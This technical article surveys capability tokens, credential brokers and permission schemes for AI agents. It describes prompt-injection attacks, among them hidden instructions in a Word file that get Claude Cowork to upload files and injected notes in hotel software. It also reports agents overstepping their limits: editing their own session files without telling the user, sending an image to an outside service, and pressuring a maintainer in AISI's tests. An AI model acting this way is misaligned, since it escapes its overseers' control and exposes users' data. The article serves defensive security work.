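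The order of these checks prevents two kinds of attack. The enforcement point verifies a token's signature before reading its contents, apart from one identifier it needs for spotting duplicates, so a stranger can't attack it with text designed to crash the software that reads tokens. It checks proof of possession last because, without a valid chain, anyone could generate a pair of keys, write a token that names the public key and permits everything, and prove possession of the private key.

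A token is usually 1 to 4 kilobytes. Credentials normally go in a request's header, but a chain of two or more tokens often exceeds the size limit that web servers place on headers, so Niyikiza recommends sending the chain in the request body.

### Choosing between the formats

Asor's September 2026 draft takes much the same approach as Niyikiza's, and Asor, who works at Attenu, intends the two to converge. The draft is addressed to WIMSE, an IETF group that works on identifying programs to one another.

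Asor's tokens instead name permitted operations in a hierarchy, so `crm.*` covers `crm.read` and anything else that begins with `crm.`. This is shorter than listing every tool, but it may also cover operations added later. Limits such as a maximum number of rows apply to the whole token rather than to one tool's arguments. A child can therefore add new limits freely, which Niyikiza's rule about argument names often prevents.

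The proofs of possession also differ. Asor uses DPoP, an existing OAuth method. According to Niyikiza, a DPoP proof covers the web address and type of a request but not the arguments of a tool call. Someone who could alter a request in transit might be able to change the amount without invalidating the proof, although encrypting the connection would normally prevent that.

*Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), another Internet-Draft, builds on token exchange and keeps a server involved, partly so that revoking one permission immediately cancels those derived from it. Asor regards the online and offline designs as two halves of one system. A server that takes part in every delegation already has a record of what each parent was allowed to do, while an offline enforcement point has to derive this from the delegation chain.

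| Format | Who can verify a token | Who can narrow it | Whether a stolen copy works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | The service that issued it | Any holder | Yes, unless a caveat prevents it |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Any holder, unless it is sealed | Usually |
| Token exchange | Depends on the token issued | The authorization server | Depends on the token issued |
| Niyikiza | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Any holder, up to the maximum depth | No, the thief also needs the private key |
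| Asor | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Any holder, up to the maximum depth | No, the thief also needs the private key |

Token exchange may well be enough for the accounts department, since its agents and payment tool all belong to one company. The payments take minutes to prepare, so a few extra server requests add little delay. The offline formats make more sense when agents delegate constantly or when the enforcement point belongs to another organisation, such as the bank.

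### What a valid token still permits

Niyikiza states that a token doesn't restrict which of the permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often. The payment sub-agent can pay Halden €420 for an invoice that doesn't exist, then do so again. The token caps each payment but not the total, so a sub-agent that paid €500 every second for ten minutes would pay out €300,000. Capping the total requires a separate budget that the enforcement point tracks.

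The orchestrator is a more attractive target than the payment sub-agent. The draft has no token that lets an agent delegate a permission without also being able to use it, so the holder of R1 can call the payment tool directly and pay up to €5,000 to any of the 20 suppliers. A compromised orchestrator can also help the attacker by deriving a narrower token, for example one that permits payments only to a supplier the attacker controls, and the chain would pass every check. As with the registry that Cai and colleagues proposed, the agent at the top must hold every permission it hands out.

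The scheme also assumes that the issuer and the enforcement point are trustworthy. Anyone who controls the issuer's private key can create a root token for any payment, and the chain will look valid. An enforcement point that doesn't compare permissions, whether through malice or a bug, will accept the widened token from 9:08.

A thief who steals a holder's private key can do anything the holder's tokens permit until they expire. The draft leaves earlier revocation to other mechanisms. If the payment sub-agent can read its own key, hostile text can get it to send the key to an outside address, and the thief can then sign payments from another machine until the token expires at 9:15.

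## Checking every call and holding credentials outside the model

In the safer designs, the model only proposes calls. The real password or key stays with the enforcement point or with a credential broker, a program that adds the key to a request after the enforcement point approves it. Hostile text can't make the agent send out the key because the agent has no way to read it.

### One payment from proposal to result

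Suppose the accounts department runs both programs on a separate server, the only machine with the key to the company's bank account. The payment sub-agent is about to pay Halden €420.

1. The model emits a tool call with the tool's name, the supplier and the amount. The agent loop, which runs outside the sandbox, attaches the sub-agent's capability token and sends the call to the enforcement point.
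2. The enforcement point identifies the sub-agent from the token and ignores anything the call's text claims about who is asking.
3. It compares the tool, supplier and amount with the token, and the running total with the day's budget.
4. It looks up Halden's account number in the company's records.
5. The broker fetches the bank key from an encrypted store, adds it to the request and sends the request to the bank's fixed address.
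6. The enforcement point logs the bank's reply, removes any credentials from it and returns the payment reference, which enters the model's context.

A hostile invoice can change what the model proposes in the first step. The other steps are ordinary code, which never treats the invoice's text as instructions.

In Anthropic's service for long-running agents, Claude calls MCP tools through a proxy, and each call carries a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses that token to find the right credentials in a vault, then calls the outside service. Neither Claude nor the agent loop ever has the credentials. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system for healthcare that puts a small proxy container beside each agent. An attacker who takes over the agent can't read the keys but can still send requests through the proxy, so the proxy also limits the requests' rate, size and destination.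 The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) ties each token to one agent's verified identity and logs the delegation chain with every call.

An enforcement point can also replace a risky call with a safer one. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) sorts actions into seven classes and gives the riskier classes a fixed substitute. A command to overwrite records becomes a preview of the changes, and a large payment becomes a draft for a person to approve. The threshold for a large payment doesn't rise when the agent has more budget left.

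GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes coding agents whose writes stay in a buffer until the agents finish. Ordinary code then checks the whole batch and can, for example, allow at most three pull requests (proposed code changes) and remove secrets from the text. The agents can't react to the result of a write, which would matter less for a weekly batch of invoices than for a live conversation.

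### How a secret in the context gets out

A model can repeat anything in its context, and the software around it keeps copies of that context. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) traces where a key can go after someone pastes it into a prompt: the conversation history, logs, long-term memory, error messages and code the model writes. Deleting the original message leaves these copies in place, and a later injection needs to reach only one of them to expose the key.

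A model can still leak a key after being told to keep it secret. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (Mehta and Agarwal, 2026) describes a Microsoft agent that found a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its report, and stored it in its memory next to a reminder not to use it. A filter that searches outgoing text for the key can also miss an encoded copy. The phishing prompt in Anthropic's exercise told Claude to encode the stolen credentials before sending them.

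Moving the key from the prompt to the agent's environment isn't much safer. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by the agent can read a secret stored there, and recommends using a broker where possible.

In Anthropic's earlier design, an attacker who got the tokens from the container could start new, unrestricted sessions. Narrower permissions make a stolen token less useful, but Anthropic didn't want to rely on them alone. To choose a permission narrow enough to be harmless, a developer has to predict what a model could do with it, and that gets harder as models improve.

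Kenney and colleagues tested a broker made by their employer, Corvic. Code in a sandbox made an authenticated request to GitHub without having the key. The same code then sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, and no key came back. All 16 checks gave the expected result. These were basic checks of whether the product works, and they didn't cover redirects or a compromised destination. A broker could pass them all and still send the key to an attacker if an approved site redirected the request.

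One connection in the test failed because the broker put the key in a request header, but the service expected it in the web address. Kenney and colleagues also point out that a broker doesn't narrow the key's permissions. If the key allows any payment, the only limit on the sub-agent is the check in front of the broker.

### When the model chooses the customer

A check can work as designed and still let the model make a choice it shouldn't. In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in hotel-management software that keeps many hotels' records in one database. Three of the four authors work for Fandaqah, the company that runs the software.

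A common design gives the agent a tool such as `get_reservations(hotel_id, limit)`. The model fills in the hotel ID, and the server checks that the user has access to that hotel. This protects hotels the user has no access to. But a manager with access to three hotels may be working on only one, and hostile text can lead the model to name another. The check still passes because the manager has access to all three.

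Baig and colleagues call the model a "stochastic deputy". Like Hardy's compiler, it can use its permissions for the wrong person. But it can choose differently on identical input and can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, so a programmer can't correct it the way they would correct a compiler.

Their alternative is to remove the hotel from the tool's arguments. The model calls `get_reservations(limit)`, and the server takes the hotel from the session, so the model can't name another hotel in the call.

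The experiment compared the two designs, plus a third that kept the argument and added an instruction never to retrieve another hotel's data. It consisted of 373 trials with eight models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 mini and three versions of GPT-5.6. In one group of trials, the user gave a plausible reason for wanting another hotel's figures, such as preparing a comparison. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

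| Design | Trials that returned another hotel's data |
|---|---|
| Model names the hotel, server validates it | 26 of 41 (63%, range 48–76%) |
| Session fixes the hotel | None through the tool, but 12 of 56 by changing the session |
| Model names the hotel, prompt forbids others | 0 of 33 (range 0–10%) |

In the first design, the server granted every request that a model made for another hotel. The three GPT-5.6 versions declined in all 15 of their trials and the other models leaked in all 26 of theirs, so the 63% leak rate depends on the mix of models tested.

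Whether these were leaks is debatable. The user had access to all three hotels and asked for the comparison, so a real manager might have been annoyed by a refusal. The result matters if the session was supposed to cover one hotel. Baig and colleagues' formal security goal requires only that a session stay within the user's full access, and all 26 disclosures did. Removing the argument therefore helps here only if the session is also limited to one hotel.

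The more obvious attacks were a fake system order and an instruction hidden in a guest's note. In the first design, these succeeded in 46 of 132 trials (35%, range 27–43%). Gemini leaked in 27 of 36 trials, Claude in none of 26, and the GPT-5.6 versions in none of 30. GPT-5.4 mini followed the fake system order all 18 times but never followed the hidden note. A company that relies on the model to resist attacks would have to test it against each kind, and test again whenever it changed models.

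The prompt that forbade other hotels also had a perfect record, but only 18 of its 33 trials could show whether the instruction helped. Those 18 used Claude, which had leaked every time without it. The other 15 used GPT-5.6, which had declined the same request without the instruction. The instruction clearly changed Claude's behaviour, but 18 trials are too few to show that it always would.

### Twelve agents that changed their own session

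The 12 leaks in the second design resulted from changes made outside the tool. The test kept each session's hotel in an ordinary file, and some agents had a command line. The tool didn't let agents name another hotel, but 11 of 13 Gemini agents and 1 of 13 GPT-5.4 mini agents changed the session's hotel and called the tool again without telling the user.

Seven agents edited the file they had been given, and five wrote a new one. The researchers' first detector looked for unfamiliar files, so it found only the five new ones. A few agents in other trials used a different trial's session file, and the log attributed their calls to the session's rightful owner. In one case this made it look as if a Claude agent had obeyed an injection when it hadn't.

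Fandaqah's real system lists the user's hotels in a signed token, which an agent can't alter without the signing key. The server refused every altered or unsigned token that the researchers sent. They didn't test whether it would accept a newly created valid token.

All 12 agents had a command line, so the researchers at first thought this explained the forgeries. They tested this with paired runs of Claude in the second design, changing only whether the agent had access outside the tool interface and keeping the model, prompt, tools and session the same. Claude leaked nothing in either the 15 runs with the tools alone or the 15 runs that added a command line and file access. The confidence interval for the leak rate is 0–20% in each set of runs.

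Baig and colleagues conclude that an agent needs such access to forge a session, but that not every model with that access forges one. They warn that the paired runs cover only one model, and that two small open models had too few trials to give a rate for either. The model in the paired runs hadn't forged a session in the earlier tests, so repeating the runs with Gemini would have been more informative. Developers can't control what the next model will be inclined to do, but they can take away the command line or protect the session file.

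### Closing the other routes

Saltzer and Schroeder's complete mediation is difficult to achieve because there is often more than one way to reach a resource. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) points out that agents can skip the broker if they keep working credentials of their own. In the invoice system, a forgotten copy of the bank key in the payment sub-agent's settings would let the sub-agent reach the bank without going through the enforcement point.

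An approved query can also reach data that the check didn't cover. Suppose a tool fetches one hotel's reservations and adds each guest's details from a shared customer table. If the check covers only the reservations, the query may return customer records that belong to another hotel. In Fandaqah's database, 15.72% of the rows in one such relationship linked records from different hotels, and every cross-hotel record the researchers inspected had a name and telephone number.

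Where the check runs determines what happens when someone leaves a route to the data unprotected. Fandaqah's live system applies the hotel filter in application code, so any program that connects to the database another way can read every hotel's records. The stronger version puts the rule in the database, so direct queries to the protected tables fail. The researchers ran that version only on a local copy, because changing the live database needed separate approval.

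The stronger version was also faster in the researchers' measurements. For a user with 20 hotels, the median query took about 1.5 seconds with the database rule and 10 seconds with the live system's filter. The researchers attribute most of the difference to a missing index, so it reflects Fandaqah's database more than the two approaches.

### The approved address that let files out

Claude Cowork's network filter had to allow `api.anthropic.com`, because the product can't work without Anthropic's API. According to Anthropic, an outside researcher showed how a malicious file in the user's folder could exploit this. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude read other files in the folder and uploaded them with the attacker's key. The filter allowed the upload because it went to an approved address.

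PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published two days after Cowork's release, demonstrates this kind of attack. A Word document contained hidden instructions, in white one-point type, for Claude to upload the largest file available, a loan estimate with partial social security numbers. Cowork didn't ask the user to approve anything. PromptArmor says the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the same weakness in Claude's chat service, and that Anthropic had acknowledged it but not fixed it.

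Cowork already kept the user's credentials outside the virtual machine. This didn't help because the attacker supplied a different key instead of stealing the user's. Defences against credential theft don't stop an attacker who wants the agent to log in to the attacker's account.

Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that intercepts and reads traffic to Anthropic's interface. The proxy passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so it rejects requests with the attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from another address.

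The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. But code that took full control of the virtual machine might tamper with the proxy or bypass it, so the fix depends partly on keeping the agent's code from gaining that control.

Anthropic now thinks of each approved address as a "capability grant", since it gives the agent every function available there. Anthropic had allowed access to its interface for model requests, which also allowed file uploads to any Anthropic account. The same problem could arise if the invoice reader had access to a cloud storage service to download attachments. Unless the enforcement point checked the account and the operation, an attacker could use that access to upload the supplier ledger to another account on the service.

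### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. Mehta and Agarwal, who work on it, say that ordinary behaviour, with no attacker involved, prompted its redesign.

In one early test, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read its own source code, worked out how the login worked and got a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens to its file system. In another case, the agent needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for it, so it sent the image to a free online text-recognition service. It was a test image, but customer data could have left the same way.

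Microsoft moved the agent's commands and tools into a small virtual machine and kept the agent loop and security rules outside. Programs in the virtual machine still request credentials as usual, but they receive a handle, a placeholder that is useless elsewhere. When a program sends a request with the handle, a proxy outside the machine checks the request and replaces the handle with a short-lived credential.

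Each handle works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A handle for pushing code to one repository won't work for another, even though both are on GitHub. Each handle therefore permits much less than the address filter that failed in Cowork.

Microsoft's *Security overview* describes the credential flow in two slightly different ways. In its list of steps, a separate identity service gives the tool process a short-lived token, but in a later passage, the proxy attaches the token and the tool's code never handles it. The two passages agree only if the "token" in the first is a handle rather than the real token. The difference matters because code in the virtual machine could copy a real token and use it until it expired.

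According to the documentation, an agent that lacks permission for an action can ask the user to approve it, and the action then runs with the user's credentials. The credentials aren't kept afterwards, but a misled agent could still ask a busy user to approve something the agent's own permissions would have prevented.

The handles don't protect secrets that arrive as data. A legitimate command can return a password or a connection string, which then enters the model's context like any other text. Microsoft is internally testing a filter to remove such secrets, but it can remove only those it recognises.

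An agent can also take the wrong action with the correct credential. Microsoft had told the agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check, and the agent went ahead because the situation resembled an earlier one in its memory. A person must now approve every change to a production system, and the agent can't delete anything. Microsoft is building a separate guard that would check the operation, its target and the evidence for it, and let low-risk changes through.

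Mehta and Agarwal admit they still find gaps. In one they recently closed, the agent could carry out a blocked action through a different execution channel, where the check didn't run. In another, an MCP server could expand what its tools did after Microsoft approved it, and the protocol had no way to detect the change.

### The cost of trusting one component

A broker moves keys from many places into one. An attacker who takes over the broker may get all the keys and can also skip the checks. If the broker stops working, so does every agent that depends on it.

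In April, MITRE's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) recorded a serious flaw of this kind in the gateway for Azure SRE Agent. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-29903 · Microsoft · Azure Sre Agent* (2026) explains that the gateway checked whether a caller's token was valid, but not whether the caller belonged to the agent's organisation. People from other organisations could silently watch commands, the model's reasoning and sensitive credentials as they passed through. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox does not protect them from an outsider who can listen at the gateway.

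A broker can also be compromised before it is installed. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway that connects software to many companies' models, so it often holds a key for each company. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says these versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to an outside address. Trend Micro put the package's normal downloads at 3.4 million a day.

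Keeping the keys in a broker still seems better than leaving them where agents can read them. A broker runs fixed code that a security team can inspect, and it doesn't follow instructions written in an invoice. But this argument weakens as the broker handles more services and exceptions, because each one adds code that can go wrong, as Anthropic's own proxy did.

Splitting the broker into several, each with only some of the credentials, limits what an attacker can steal from any one of them. GitHub's design relies on three privileged containers: a firewall, a proxy for model requests and a gateway for MCP tools. The proxy holds the model keys and the gateway holds the tool keys, so an attacker who steals one set doesn't automatically get the other. The accounts department could similarly give the reader and the payment sub-agent separate brokers. A flaw in the reader's broker might then expose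 the mailbox, but not the bank key, because that broker wouldn't hold it.

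## Choosing, expiring and revoking permissions

Cryptography can stop a sub-agent from widening its token, but someone still has to decide what the token permits. *Delegation Without Trust* measured how much that decision can matter by simulating 2,000 delegations in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised sub-agent could take all 8,100 actions with ordinary bearer credentials, but only 1.5 on average with a token limited to its sub-task. The simulated tokens covered exactly what each sub-task needed, whereas in a real system someone has to work that out, often before anyone knows what the task will involve.

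### Permissions a developer sets in advance

A developer who writes permissions before the system runs can take time over them, and no hostile text has arrived yet, but one set of permissions then has to serve many tasks. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for sending email. An agent needs the tool when the user wants to send Alice an update. When the user only wants a summary of unread emails, a hostile email could get the agent to use the same tool to send the inbox to a stranger. A single set of permissions would either leave this attack possible or block the update to Alice.

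Rules can also conflict. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, analysed a policy for a customer-service agent and found that the agent could never delete a customer, because one rule required a combination of permissions that another prohibited. Someone would probably notice a missing permission sooner than an excessive one, an argument Saltzer and Schroeder made for fail-safe defaults. A permission can also become too broad without anyone changing it, as the agents using it become more capable.

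### Internet access at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026. It kept the agents in virtual machines but gave them internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

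The connection that let agents fetch software also let them contact strangers and send files. No agent broke out of its sandbox. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) calls this an authority failure rather than a containment failure, because the agents could do more than anyone had meant to authorise.

AISI had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It now requires a justification for internet access and is building finer network controls. A list of approved addresses might not have been enough, since the agent targeted a project on GitHub, where developers also publish many of the tools an agent might need. An effective rule would have had to allow downloads from GitHub while blocking account creation and proposed code changes.

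The conditions were unusual because AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters, and some prompts gave the agent the false impression that the challenge couldn't be solved within the rules. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 actions, and AISI isn't sure how far the model believed the targets were real. It is therefore hard to say how often agents would behave this way elsewhere, but the access would have been too broad in any case.

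### Leaving the choice to the user or the orchestrator

Users who grant permissions during a task know what the task is for, but they tire of approval requests and may not know which permissions it needs. In one of Shi and colleagues' tests, a person reviewed every set of permissions and no attack succeeded. The test assumed that the reviewer would never allow payments to just anyone and would recognise a malicious address, but a busy accounts clerk might be less careful.

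The orchestrator can choose permissions without interrupting anyone, and it has information about what each sub-agent is about to do. But it has often processed text from strangers by then, and Niyikiza warns that a valid, narrower token can still help an attacker.

It therefore matters whether the orchestrator chooses permissions before or after it reads incoming email. If it creates the payment sub-agent's token at 9:00, using only the user's request and the company's supplier list, an email it opens at 9:05 can't influence the token. But at 9:00 it may not know which suppliers have sent invoices, so it would have to permit payments to all 20. If it waited until 9:10, it could permit payments to only three, but a hostile email might have influenced which three.

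Limits can also get lost without an attacker. *MasDrift* (2026), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, describes how a user's goal can persist through every handoff while the limits on it weaken and then disappear. For example, a user might ask the orchestrator to prepare the week's payments but not send them, and a sub-agent two steps down might be told only to handle the payments.

In some systems, the orchestrator sets permissions indirectly, by choosing which sub-agent gets the work. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) tested whether a sub-agent's displayed identity, such as the name of its model, could mislead the orchestrator when it chooses. The orchestrator acted on a risky response in 72% of the cases where other evidence contradicted it.

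*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests "meta-permissions", which limit the permissions an agent may grant to others, and suggests that an agent unable to judge a delegation should ask an outside verifier to approve it. In the invoice system, the verifier could be ordinary code that refuses to issue a payment token for any supplier without an unpaid invoice in the company's records. That would stop the attacker from adding a new payee, as long as the agents that read email can't write to those records.

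### Progent and permissions written from the request

A program can also derive the permissions from the user's request before any agent reads anything else. In *DelegateGuard* (2026), a trusted component turns the request into a first grant, which specifies the purpose, the permitted operations, the kinds of data, the places the data may go and how many times agents may delegate. Later grants can only narrow it. In one example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator passes the formatting to another agent. The formatter needs the text but not permission to send it anywhere.

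This is harder when the request doesn't reveal what the task needs. Progent has a language model write rules about which tools and arguments the agent may use, and the model can propose changes as the task goes on. Ordinary code checks every call and blocks anything that no rule allows. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email:

1. The first rules allow only a search for that email.
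2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. These widen the permissions, so they need approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model limits posting to that name. This narrows the permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. No rule allows the agent to send email, and adding one would need approval.

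The model doesn't decide whether a change widens the permissions. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that rules $P$ allow, new rules $P'$ take effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

Progent uses a solver to check whether an agent's new rules allow any call that its old rules don't. Niyikiza similarly requires that a child token allow no call that its parent doesn't.

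Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, an older model, as both the agent and the writer of the rules. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel and office tasks with hidden hostile instructions, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and many of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. They also report that the agents completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it.

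In these tests, Progent approved every widening automatically to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the results mainly show that the model wrote good rules. Rules written once from the request and never changed already reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Refusing every widening did slightly better than approving them all. Only 6% of the proposed changes were widenings, so a person who had to approve them would see few requests.

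*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that hostile text in a tool's result may lead the model to loosen the rules. The solver would detect the change, but detection helps only if someone then rejects the change. Progent reduces the risk by making the model decide whether a change is needed before it sees the result. Attacks aimed at the updates raised the attack success rate only slightly, even when updates were approved automatically.

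Progent may reduce task completion more than its developers found. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, who were comparing it with their own system, ran it on AgentDojo without any attacks. The agent completed 68% of the tasks, compared with about 81% without protection. The generated rules often allowed only the values the model had predicted, so they blocked legitimate calls that used other values.

Shi and colleagues also tried Progent on a coordinator with six specialist sub-agents, and Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had worked before. But all the agents shared one set of rules, so a compromised web-browsing agent would have had any payment permission the banking agent needed at that moment. Progent can also keep separate rules for each sub-agent, which would suit the invoice system better.

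### Permission that outlasts its step

A well-chosen permission can become too broad once the agent finishes the step that required it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a system that cancels such permissions in coding agents. Before the task, someone writes a contract that lists what the agent can use from the start, what it may request later, which events end those extra permissions, and what it may never do.

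In one example, the agent has to add a timeout setting to a program:

1. It starts with access to one source file, a test file and the command that runs the tests.
2. It requests access to a second source file. The contract lists this request, so Portico issues temporary handles for reading and writing that file.
3. The agent edits the file using the handles.
4. The tests pass. Portico cancels the handles and removes them from the options it shows the model.
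5. If the agent tries an old handle again, Portico refuses.

Only certain events can end or renew a permission, such as the result of a test that Portico itself ran or a decision by an authenticated person. Model output saying that a step is finished or needs more time does not change the permission. Hostile text therefore can't extend a permission by causing the model to output a request for an extension.

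Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both completed the task in all ten runs. When the agent later tried to reuse a permission, Portico refused every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six separate cases, the agent tried to write to a file with an old handle. Portico blocked all six writes, and the other version carried them all out.

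These results follow almost directly from the design, since one version had no way to cancel anything. They show that Portico's code works, but not how often an agent would misuse an old permission. On fourteen tasks in real software projects, the agent did nothing forbidden even with full access, so those tasks couldn't show a security benefit either.

In 185 runs of tasks that often needed extra access, the agent completed 161 with Portico and 180 with a fixed list of permissions. With only its starting permissions, it completed about 21%. In another comparison, on real projects, it completed 31 of 42 tasks with Portico and all 42 when permissions never ended. Some contracts ended a permission too early or provided no trusted way to renew it, and sometimes the model didn't request it again.

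Portico also enforces any mistake in the contract, so if the contract lists the wrong file, Portico will grant access to it. In the main tests, the same contract set the permissions and defined what counted as a violation, so Portico's record of no violations shows only that it followed the contract.

In the invoice system, the payment sub-agent might need permission to read the supplier ledger while it matches an invoice to an order. That permission could end when the bank confirms the payment. The sub-agent could then no longer open the ledger, but any lines it had already read would still be in its context.

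### AgentCap's rules for issuing and delegating tokens

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's system, AgentCap, combines several kinds of limit in one policy. When an agent proposes a call, it declares a purpose from a fixed list. If the policy permits the call, AgentCap issues a short-lived token, which an enforcement point checks before the tool runs. In the example policy for a bank, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and allows one call. The agent must already have permission to check the balance, and the recipient must come from a trusted source.

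The policy can also forbid combinations of permissions. An agent that can both read customer records and send email can leak the records, even though each permission may be harmless alone. AgentCap refuses a token that would complete a forbidden combination in the same session. A separate program checks every pair of permissions before the system runs. This check found the unusable deletion permission.

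An agent can delegate a token, but only within strict limits. If the parent token permits action $a$ on resource $r$, with a budget of $b$ calls, expiry time $e$ and $d$ further delegations, a child token must satisfy

$$a' = a, \quad r' = r, \quad b' \le b, \quad e' \le e, \quad d' < d$$

A delegated token keeps the same action and resource, and only its budget, lifetime and delegation depth can shrink. Suppose the orchestrator has a token for four payments from the company's account. It can give a sub-agent a token for two payments that expires sooner. With Niyikiza's format, it could also limit those payments to Halden, but here a developer would have to define payments to Halden as a separate resource in advance. The enforcement point only has to check that the action and resource match and compare three pairs of numbers, which leaves much less room for error than Niyikiza's comparison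 of constraints.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another prompt injection benchmark:

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Drop in tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 3.9 points |
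| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Some of the remaining attacks only tried to change the agent's written answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy left unchecked, or a value from a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. AgentCap enforced the policy correctly in those cases, but the policy was incomplete.

The results probably overstate how well the approach works. The researchers wrote each AgentDojo policy after reading the benchmark's list of user tasks, though they wrote no rules against particular attacks. A company can't list every request its staff will make, so its policy would have to be looser or would block more legitimate work. The researchers also ran each test only once, and no test used an attacker who adapted to AgentCap. They tested delegation only with scripted tests, in which AgentCap rejected all nine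 attempts to widen a delegated permission or reuse it in an unrelated session.

### How a budget of four payments limits the loss

The payment sub-agent's token caps each payment at €500 but not the total. Suppose an attacker takes over the sub-agent and makes $q$ payments a second for $t$ seconds, until the token expires. If the token has a budget of $b$ calls, then

$$\text{loss} \le 500 \times \min(b,\ q \times t)$$

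At one payment a second, different limits give very different losses:

| Limit, in addition to €500 per payment | Most payments | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Token expires after 7 minutes | 420 | €210,000 |
| Token expires after 30 seconds | 30 | €15,000 |
| Budget of four calls | 4 | €2,000 |

The expiry time is a weak limit because software can make many payments in a short time. The budget applies however quickly the payments are made, and a budget in euros can be tighter still. If the four invoices are for €420, €310, €190 and €120, a total budget of €1,040 covers them all and nearly halves the largest possible loss.

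A budget fails if the sub-agent can get a new token whenever it uses up the old one. AgentCap requests a token for each proposed call, so the one-call budget in its bank policy limits each token but doesn't limit the number of payments in a day. To cap the day's losses, the enforcement point has to count payments across all tokens.

Delegation can multiply a budget in a similar way. AgentCap's delegation rule compares each child with its parent separately. An orchestrator with a budget of four payments could therefore give three sub-agents four payments each, allowing twelve payments and a possible loss of €6,000. To limit the loss to €2,000, the enforcement point must also count every child's payments against the parent's budget.

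In *SAFEHARNESS* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a token limits time and the number of calls, but only successful calls count toward the call limit. If the bank makes a payment and its reply gets lost, the software may treat the payment as a failure and leave the budget unchanged. For payments, it is safer for the enforcement point to deduct the call first and restore it only when the bank confirms that no money moved.

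### Reducing permissions after suspicious behaviour

AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 by default. Each suspicious event, including a refused call, multiplies the score by 0.7. After two events the agent loses permission to write, and after three it loses all its permissions.

The trust score recovers slowly, because each normal action closes only 1% of the gap between the score and 1. The example bank policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for a payment. One refused call lowers the score to 0.56, and the agent would then need 79 normal actions before it could pay anyone. So an attacker who can't steal money might still stop the department's payments with a single hostile invoice that provokes a refused call.

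SafeHarness restores permissions much sooner. It sorts tools into five levels of risk and disables the riskiest remaining level each time it detects an attack. After a set number of safe actions, for example five, it restores one level. This is less disruptive, but a patient attacker could have the agent take five harmless actions and then try again.

Lin and colleagues tested SafeHarness on a system in which a second agent criticises the first one's proposed actions. With one model, successful attacks fell from 39.4% to 20.2%, and completed tasks fell from 86.5% to 77.9%. They attribute the lost tasks to blocked unsafe actions, and the share of attacked tasks that the system completed safely rose from 48.1% to 59.4%. Besides limiting permissions, SafeHarness filters inputs, has a model check risky calls and can undo changes, so these figures don't show how much the permission limits contributed.

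### Offline checking or immediate cancellation

Suppose someone in the accounts department notices at 9:08 that an attacker has taken over the payment sub-agent, whose token expires at 9:15. An enforcement point that checks tokens offline will keep accepting the token for another seven minutes, because the signature is still valid. Niyikiza describes this as an inherent drawback of offline checking and recommends short lifetimes to limit the damage.

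To cancel the token at once, the department has to notify every enforcement point that might accept it. Each one could keep a list of cancelled tokens and remove each token when it expires. If an enforcement point can't get the latest list, it must either refuse calls that may be legitimate or risk accepting a cancelled token.

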